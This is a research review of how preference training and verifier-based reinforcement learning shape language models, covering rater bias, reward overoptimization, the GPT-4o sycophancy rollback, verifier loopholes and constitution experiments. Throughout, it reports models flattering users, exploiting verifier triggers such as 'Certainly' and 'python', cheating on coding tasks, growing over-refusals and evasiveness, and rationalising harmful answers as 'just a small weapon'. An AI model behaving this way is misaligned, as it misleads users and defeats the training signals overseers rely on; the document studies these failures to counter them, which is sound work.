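Agreeing with users is often appropriate because they are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts comparisons from three human datasets by whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

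| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

These results weaken the simple explanation that people reward flattery. Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is correct, and its size depends on who is asked and how. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can still teach a general link between agreement and reward. Even if every comparison is right, agreement becomes a spurious cue when too few users in the data are wrong, like the grass behind cows in an image classifier's training photos.

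### Rater noise and shared bias

Suppose a user states a false belief, and an answer that corrects it deserves a reward 0.5 higher than one that agrees. Unbiased raters would prefer the correction 62 percent of the time, or 61 percent if one in ten of their choices were random.

Now suppose all the raters also value agreement at 0.8 on the same scale. The agreeing answer then leads by 0.3 and wins 57 percent of the time. As with labels, more data averages out the raters' random clicks but not their shared bias.

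Optimization can turn this small preference into a large change in behaviour. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the original model agreed with the false belief 20 percent of the time and β is 0.1, a reward lead of 0.3 multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 20. The trained policy then agrees 83 percent of the time, although raters preferred the agreeing answer only 57 percent of the time.

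*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that the amplification persists even with unlimited data for the reward model and perfect optimization. It attributes sycophancy to the preferences themselves rather than to a failure to model them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes a related result by Shapira and colleagues, in which sycophancy rises or falls depending on whether endorsing the user correlates with high reward among the original model's answers.

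Random labeling errors can still make a policy worse when data is limited and the policy can move far from that data. Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of rater error, including randomly flipping one label in ten. The reward models remained accurate on held-out comparisons, but the policies trained on them performed much worse.

### When more reward means worse answers

A policy can exploit its reward model even when the labels are perfect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human judgment. The large model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers without error. Gao et al. trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimized answers against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the small and large models.

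The measured reward kept rising, while the true reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the true reward closely follows

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data (this β is not the strength of the KL penalty). For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the true reward would peak at 1.0 when choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would reduce it to 0.66, even though the chosen answers would have higher measured rewards.

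Independent noise in the reward model can't by itself explain why true reward falls. If the noise is normally distributed and varies as much as true quality does, half of every gain in measured reward is real, so true reward still rises. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the training data. For example, length may indicate quality among ordinary answers but not among very long ones.

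Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward the policy could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The backflip needed fewer than half as many comparisons, probably because it depends on a few positions and speeds and because people kept judging new attempts. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early.

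Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the value of extra comparisons more precisely. They found that the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. By this formula, that 500-fold increase raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent, as long as K is large enough. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow only with the logarithm of M, since optimizing further risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

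The same pattern held when random noise changed 33.6 percent of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. Random errors may have done less harm here than in the robot tasks because the policies could choose only among answers the original model had produced. As in Gao's experiments, a reward model supplied the labels, so neither study covers biases that human raters share.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* reports that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Adding a correction for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

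### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

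Unlike the independent raters in Sharma's experiment, the raters in this case were the people receiving the flattery. Their ratings also helped OpenAI decide whether the update was ready. The company had tried the model on a small group of users, and its usual measures for such trials include thumbs ratings, direct comparisons and usage patterns. The results were good, as one would expect from a test that shares a bias with the training signal. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results.

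OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the explanation doesn't separate the effects of these changes from that of the thumbs ratings. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

### Correcting one bias at a time

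Several recent methods try to remove a known bias from an existing reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) presents a way to correct scores at inference time for five stylistic features, including length and paragraph count. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes removing the part of a reward model's internal representation that separates agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement.

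The second method had mixed results. The researchers measured how often five open reward models switched from a correct judgment to favouring the user's suggestion. Before the correction, the rates ranged from 11.7 to 86.9 percent, depending on the model and the test. The correction reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 36.5 to 16.0 percent on one set of varied questions, but raised another model's rate from 75.6 to 88.7 percent on a set of mathematics questions.

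A correction can also fix the problem it targets but cause a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. Confident wording apparently became an easier way to earn reward once length was penalized.

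Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction of a reward model's bias from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set, because the policy may produce different kinds of answers after training on the corrected reward. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction worked.

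Better comparisons could prevent some of these biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing raters from a more representative population and balancing the data to include enough cases where the user is wrong. This would not remove every cause of sycophancy. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with no further training.

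Developers can avoid learned reward models where an automatic verifier can check the answer, but many qualities people want from a chatbot have no such check. For these qualities, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction to the reward by optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected version, then measuring changes in the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of the policies' responses.

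## Reinforcement learning from verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier can compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the results as rewards, and most open reasoning models now depend on it. RLVR needs no human raters, so it avoids their preference for agreeable answers, but verifiers also make errors.

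Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". In one audit, four configurations of common verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of reference answers that had been rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. Language models that act as verifiers tend instead to accept wrong answers, and some have accepted a response that consisted only of a colon.

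### Marking answers in groups

In the most common version of RLVR, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one of four answers is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

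If a verifier randomly accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks to J = 1 − a − b, as with noisy labels. Subtracting the group's average reward leaves only that difference. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues in which a model learns more slowly when J is between 0 and 1, drifts when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative.

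Dividing by the standard deviation makes wrong acceptances and wrong rejections differ in their effects. Suppose J is 0.3 and one answer in ten is right. In a large group, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 1.8 if all the errors are wrong rejections, but by only 0.7 if they are all wrong acceptances. When nine answers in ten are right, the two figures swap. This may partly explain why wrong acceptances did more damage in Rad's experiments on code, where the model was usually wrong. With J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

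Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, flipped the rewards on 40 percent of questions, which reduces J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped just 30 percent, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. These experiments used PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, so they test the general principle rather than the group formula.

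Other studies found larger drops in performance from less noise. In one, flipping 10 percent of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping the rewards of whole groups up to 15 percent of the time kept the best result within 2 points of normal. In another, which combined a fixed training length with a KL penalty, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. J gives the direction of learning, but a developer with a limited budget may never reach the accuracy that error-free rewards would have produced.

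### Delay, plateau and collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on a simple arithmetic task: adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the exact answer, the researchers could add errors of their choice to a perfect verifier and track the model's true accuracy alongside its rewards. They trained two models for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers per question.

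Random errors keep the same rate throughout training, but the rate of a systematic error can change because the model can learn to write more of the kind of answer that the verifier wrongly accepts.

The table shows the percentage of answers that were right on 500 new questions.

| Verifier's errors | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
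| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random verifier errors mostly made accuracy rise more slowly, and it still ended near the level reached with error-free training. But when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo did not fully catch up within 500 steps.

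Systematic wrong rejections also caused a delay. When the verifier rejected right answers that used a common way of marking formulas, the models stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic normally. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at the arithmetic, though after a longer delay. A model can't adapt this way if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions, because it then has nothing to learn from on those questions.

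Systematic wrong acceptances could cause accuracy to plateau too early. A verifier that accepted approximate answers was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every answer in a group then got the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled. A model that plateaus may still have the skill. The Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" error solved 90.0 percent of questions at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0 percent for the model trained without errors.

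In a collapse, accuracy falls during training. The models trained with the "python" error wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, and took their final answer from that output, instead of just adding the word to a normal solution. In one example, the model gave about −33.05 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. "Certainly", by contrast, opened ordinary step-by-step arithmetic.

### Which errors a model learns to exploit

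To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger, meaning a feature that makes the verifier accept an answer. They compute each answer's advantage using a perfect verifier and then average it over the answers that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the answers yᵢ in Sₜ.

Here Sₜ is the set of answers containing trigger t, and A* is the advantage based on correct marks. Suppose two of four answers are right, so right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong answers have an advantage of −1. If three answers contain the trigger phrase and two of those are right, the phrase's conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A positive value means that answers with the phrase are better than average even without the verifier's error.

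The researchers then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Each phrase initially appeared in 5 to 15 percent of answers. The four phrases below illustrate the main outcomes.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
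| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse. The model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau even when they were rare, because the model learned them along with the correct solutions they appeared in.

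Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually faded and did no harm. This is slightly surprising because the verifier rewarded every answer that contained one. They probably faded because correct answers without them were more common and earned the same reward, so training strengthened that style of solution instead.

A verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to these outcomes. The researchers changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. It then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to aim too high or too low. The "python" trigger had no effect on an instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word. Models also did not exploit the trigger when the verifier accepted answers containing it only half of the time.

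With a perfect verifier at every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued still improved, but later. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect verifier at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer and provided no learning signal, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

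The task is artificial, but the results held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. Similar failures occur with real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the verifier was a language model that tended to accept any response with a suitable opening. After training, 94.26 percent of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

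### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Many real errors are less general than a magic word. For example, a programming task's tests may miss one particular bug and so accept every program with that bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such errors affect training, using MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred automatically generated tests per task.

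Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests or only the added ones as the verifier. There were five pairs of runs, and the runs in each pair differed only in the verifier. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected what the models learned. On new tasks marked with the added tests, the models trained with the stricter verifier scored just 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75 points.

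Although the difference was small, the extra tests did catch real errors. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones, and found that about 48 percent were actually wrong. In two other model families, the figures were 45 and 63 percent.

Although these errors are systematic, they didn't cause a plateau or collapse, because the models could learn little from them that applied more widely. A bug that passes the tests for one task usually doesn't help with another, whereas the word "Certainly" worked on every question. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was already at its long-run level in the first few steps and did not grow. The untrained models also wrote the same wrong programs, which suggests that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching a new way to cheat.

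Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, which might find more general loopholes. A check that took little compute predicted before training where the errors would be. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of wrongly rewarded code during training.

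Errors that models can't exploit may still harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors were specific to each question, as in Zhang's data, but they rewarded the model for mistakes it was already inclined to make and rejected its right answers.

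### Random rewards that raised scores

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so it shouldn't teach a model anything. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

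Since random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, the gain must come from the model, the training procedure or the test. In Shao's explanation, Qwen already tended to reason in code, and a feature of training called clipping strengthened that tendency. Clipping stops the program from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 percent without going above 1, so upward pushes on it are never cut off, while downward pushes stop at 0.72. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but the upward pushes have slightly more effect overall, so tokens that were already likely become more likely.

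Making a model more consistent can raise its score considerably. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, the untrained Qwen model's score rose from 20.6 to 53.3 percent when they sampled its answers at a lower temperature, which favours its most likely words. At that temperature, it solved 93.8 percent of the questions at least once in 16 attempts, so correct rewards probably also worked mainly by making it use a skill it already had. The questions were newly generated, so the model can't have memorized the answers. OLMo seems to have learned more, because the share of questions it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 81.0 percent before training to 96.2 percent after.

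Memorization is a competing explanation for the gains on MATH-500. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8 percent. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third group of researchers calculated that the clipping bias was too small to carry a useful signal. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which they attributed to the strength of the model.

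These explanations are partly compatible. If a model has memorized many answers, anything that makes the answers it already gives most often more likely will raise its score on problems it was trained on. Memorization best explains why Qwen's gains disappear on newer problems, but it doesn't explain the gains in other model families unless those models had also trained on the test problems. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

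The dispute affects much of the other evidence on verifier errors, since 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. But it probably doesn't affect Lv's result. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on half the questions, which makes J zero, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing. Its gain with 40 percent flipped therefore seems to have come from the information left in the rewards.

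### Traits that spread without being rewarded

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, many also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can change a language model in a similar way. It calls a trait a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it, which can happen even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

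A trait can be any property that a program can score, such as the length of an answer or agreement with the user. Let s be an answer's trait score and T the average score over all the model's answers. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The change in the average is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The first term is positive when training favours answers with high trait scores. The second covers changes in the scores themselves, and is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, because an agreeable answer stays agreeable whichever version of the model wrote it. For such a trait, the average score is E[s] before the step and E[ωs] after it. The average of ω is 1 because the probabilities must still sum to 1, so the difference between the two averages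 is the covariance of ω and s.

Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user and are right 80 percent of the time, while the other half don't follow it and are right 20 percent of the time. One training step multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.1 and of each wrong answer by 0.9. The average multiplier is then 1.06 for answers that follow the hint and 0.94 for those that don't. The covariance between following the hint and the multiplier is 0.5 × 1.06 − 0.5 = 0.03, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50 to 53 percent, although the reward depends only on being right. If no answers followed the hint, or all of them did, the covariance would be zero and the share would stay the same.

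Soubki and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the verifier rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, with three runs for each setting. After training, they gave the models wrong suggestions and measured how much the answers changed when the suggestion changed.

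| Suggestions right in training | Runs that followed almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 at each setting |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Models trained without suggestions learned the arithmetic and correctly answered 99 percent of test questions that had no suggestions. The other models could presumably have learned it too, and would have earned more reward. But copying a suggestion is easier than calculating, and once every answer in a group copies the same suggestion, they all get the same reward, so there is no signal to favour calculation, much as in Egashira's plateaus. Runs with the same setting differed, which suggests that whether a model mostly copies or calculates depends partly on chance early in training.

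The Price equation's estimates closely matched these changes. The researchers added up the estimates over the 100 training steps, and the average total for each setting was within 0.016 of the measured change. They also tracked 15 features of the internal activity of another small model while it trained on arithmetic word problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The estimated and measured changes at each step had a correlation of 0.98.

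This agreement is a weak test of a theory, because the equation is true by definition. A close match mainly shows that the researchers estimated its terms accurately. The equation also can't forecast which traits will spread over a whole run, because it uses ω, which they can measure only after the training step. It is a useful approximation that a trait grows when it covaries with reward, but training can also change the probability of answers for reasons other than their reward. The comparison between settings is stronger evidence for hitchhiking, because the same reward produced different habits depending on how often the suggestions were right.

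Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a related framework, called trait selection decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo, which studies misaligned AI, developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They hope such measurements will help settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and that developers can then change the pressures that favour misaligned traits.

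Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training instead of only at the end, and suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer shows one. But a penalty can encourage other traits. Lamparth and colleagues found that penalizing length made a model more confident and less accurate. Another option in the arithmetic experiment would be to change the data, because models trained with mostly wrong suggestions did not learn to follow them.

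## How a vague or narrow signal selects a concept a model already has

Random rewards raised one model's mathematics scores, and strong student models overrode their weak teachers' labels, probably in part because training drew out knowledge the models already had. If so, a rough signal may only have to indicate which of a model's existing concepts to use, rather than teach a concept in full. That would make vague instructions such as "do what is best for humanity" more useful than they look, but it would also mean that a few bad examples could bring out a harmful concept the model learned in pretraining.

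### Alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) applies this idea to human values. It starts with a hypothetical model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model could predict whatever they do, so it contains their values somewhere, but nobody could train an AI to act on those values without first finding them among the molecules. The trees in a simulated forest would also have to be found this way.

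Yet real networks trained only to predict their data often represent trees in a simple way, such as by the activity of one neuron. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that summarizes the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules don't matter to someone across a field, because noise in the air between them wipes that information out. A network with limited capacity does better if it keeps the summary and drops the rest. Wentworth thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that values are a component of it, as a branching pattern is of "tree". He gives a 70 percent chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values.

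Any data about what people want is only a proxy for their values, and a learner that fits good data closely will fit the proxy. But if the data is so noisy that human values fit it about as well as a model of the process that produced it, a learner that already represents human values can score well by using that representation directly. It may then never learn to model the data collection process, even though doing so would score slightly better.

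For this to work, the data has to be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how people produced it. Wentworth concedes that this window may not exist. For a rough estimate of its size, suppose raters choose between pairs of answers, 40 percent of their choices are random errors, and their stated views differ from their values on 1 percent of questions. An ideal learner that compares concepts only by how well they fit the choices would need about 75 choices to favour human values by 20 to 1 over an unrelated concept that agrees with them half the time. After about 3,700 choices, it would favour the stated views over the values by 20 to 1. With 10 percent errors, the two figures are about 3 and 170. More noise raises both limits by about the same factor, and a dataset of 100,000 choices would exceed the upper limit in both cases. A learner could keep favouring human values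 for longer if they were much simpler to represent than the stated views.

Wentworth gives this step a 10 to 20 percent chance of working if the simple representation exists. He gives the whole path about a 10 percent chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expects the main failure to be deception, which need not be intentional, because developers who try many training signals and keep the systems that seem to work are selecting for systems that look right to them.

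### What people say about values

A commenter on the essay objected that a model good enough to represent human values would also represent what people say about their values, probably in several versions for different groups. If the signal comes from what people say, these concepts will fit it better than the values themselves, and having more of them makes it more likely that one fits best. Wentworth agreed that this was why the plan would probably fail even if natural abstractions exist, and later confirmed that the estimate of 10 to 20 percent came mainly from this problem. Another commenter suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, which might be easier to find than the values themselves, but doubted that this would work.

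Sycophancy in reward models supports the objection. The models learn it from human comparisons because they fit what people approve of, even where that differs from what is true.

### One principle about the good of humanity

A written principle might avoid part of this problem because it names the intended concept instead of relying on people's judgments of individual answers. In Constitutional AI, a language model receives a question, two possible answers and a principle, and chooses the answer that better fits the principle. These choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model.

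Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, compared detailed principles with a very broad one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The detailed principles targeted five traits: a stated desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication, a tendency to take risks, and insistence on having an identity. The broad principle had nine phrasings, and each comparison used one at random. In the cleanest test, the questions and answers were the same for both sets of principles, so only the principles could explain a difference.

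A reward model with 175 billion parameters trained on the broad principle was almost as good as the specialized one at preferring harmless answers on some of the traits. It did worst on self-identity, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60 percent of the time, perhaps because that trait has little obvious connection to the good of humanity. The broad principle was not effective at 52 billion parameters and below. We would expect this if the principle selects a concept the model already has, because a smaller model may not have a good enough one.

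The broad principle also affected behaviour that the training didn't target. A reward model trained with it on 97,706 varied questions was better at recognizing harmful answers in general than one trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the training gave more guidance than the principle alone. Several of the principle's nine phrasings contrasted humanity's interests with the AI's own, and a language model had written the questions from examples about the same five traits.

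Kundu and colleagues then used the reward models to train chatbots. When they added human data on helpfulness, crowdworkers rated the resulting chatbot nearly as harmless as one trained on more detailed principles. Without that data, the chatbot became evasive after about 250 training steps. One version recommended consulting trusted human experts when asked how it would protect something essential to its survival.

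The researchers point out that the model has to interpret the broad principle itself. Its interpretation presumably depends on the pretraining data, so it will vary with culture, language and era. The objection to Wentworth's argument applies here too, since the phrase may select a concept of what people have written about the good of humanity. The tests also measured mainly what the models said, which may differ from what a more autonomous system would do.

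### Rewarding beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves it in others. The OpenAI researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning data, while a baseline used the same compute on standard data only.

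The trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. In a stricter test, the researchers rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and cheating in code. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

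To test whether the conversations alone caused the improvement, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness and instruction-following instead. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. Rewarding beneficial traits therefore seems to have strengthened something that carries over across domains.

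Some of the change came from greater caution, as refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chat. But even on questions that both models answered, the trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests. The average improvement was smaller, at 3.6 points, on 16 tests that used real user data, so artificial test questions may exaggerate the effect.

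It is also unclear whether there is a single "aligned" trait to select. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.107. That correlation is higher than chance would produce, but low enough that the tests could be measuring several partly separate traits.

Jagadeesh and colleagues next tried to undo the training by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

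| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model rewarded for beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread beyond medical advice much less in the model rewarded for beneficial traits. The comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have made the model just as resistant. The result therefore doesn't show that the beneficial traits were responsible.

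In a separate test that did use the baseline with equal compute, the researchers put a prompt before each conversation telling the model to act as a bad medical adviser. Average scores on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the baseline and from 0.455 to about 0.336 for the trained model. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore prompts.

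### Rules with and without reasons

If training works by selecting a concept, explaining why a rule exists might select a more general concept than stating the rule alone would. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in November 2026 with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote three versions of a constitution with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. One version gave no reasons. Another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the pro-America one. For example, its reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

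The models almost always chose the cheeses listed in their constitutions. When asked why, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, while the model with value-grounded rules cited benefits to America. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking the rules.

In one experiment, the models earned rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests, and the models trained on constitutions to 60 percent. By 120 steps, the rates were about equal. The delay was about as long for a model trained without the rule against harm, so it did not depend on that rule. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, the models with constitutions reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon".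 The original model did so before 34 percent of its harmful answers.

The reasons given in the constitution made little difference, as all three versions led to similar rates of harmful answers and similar excuses. In another experiment, which rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models with assigned and value-grounded rules cheated about equally often. But on text tasks unlike the ones in training, both still cheated about half as often as the original model, so the constitutions had some lasting effect outside the behaviour the rewards targeted.

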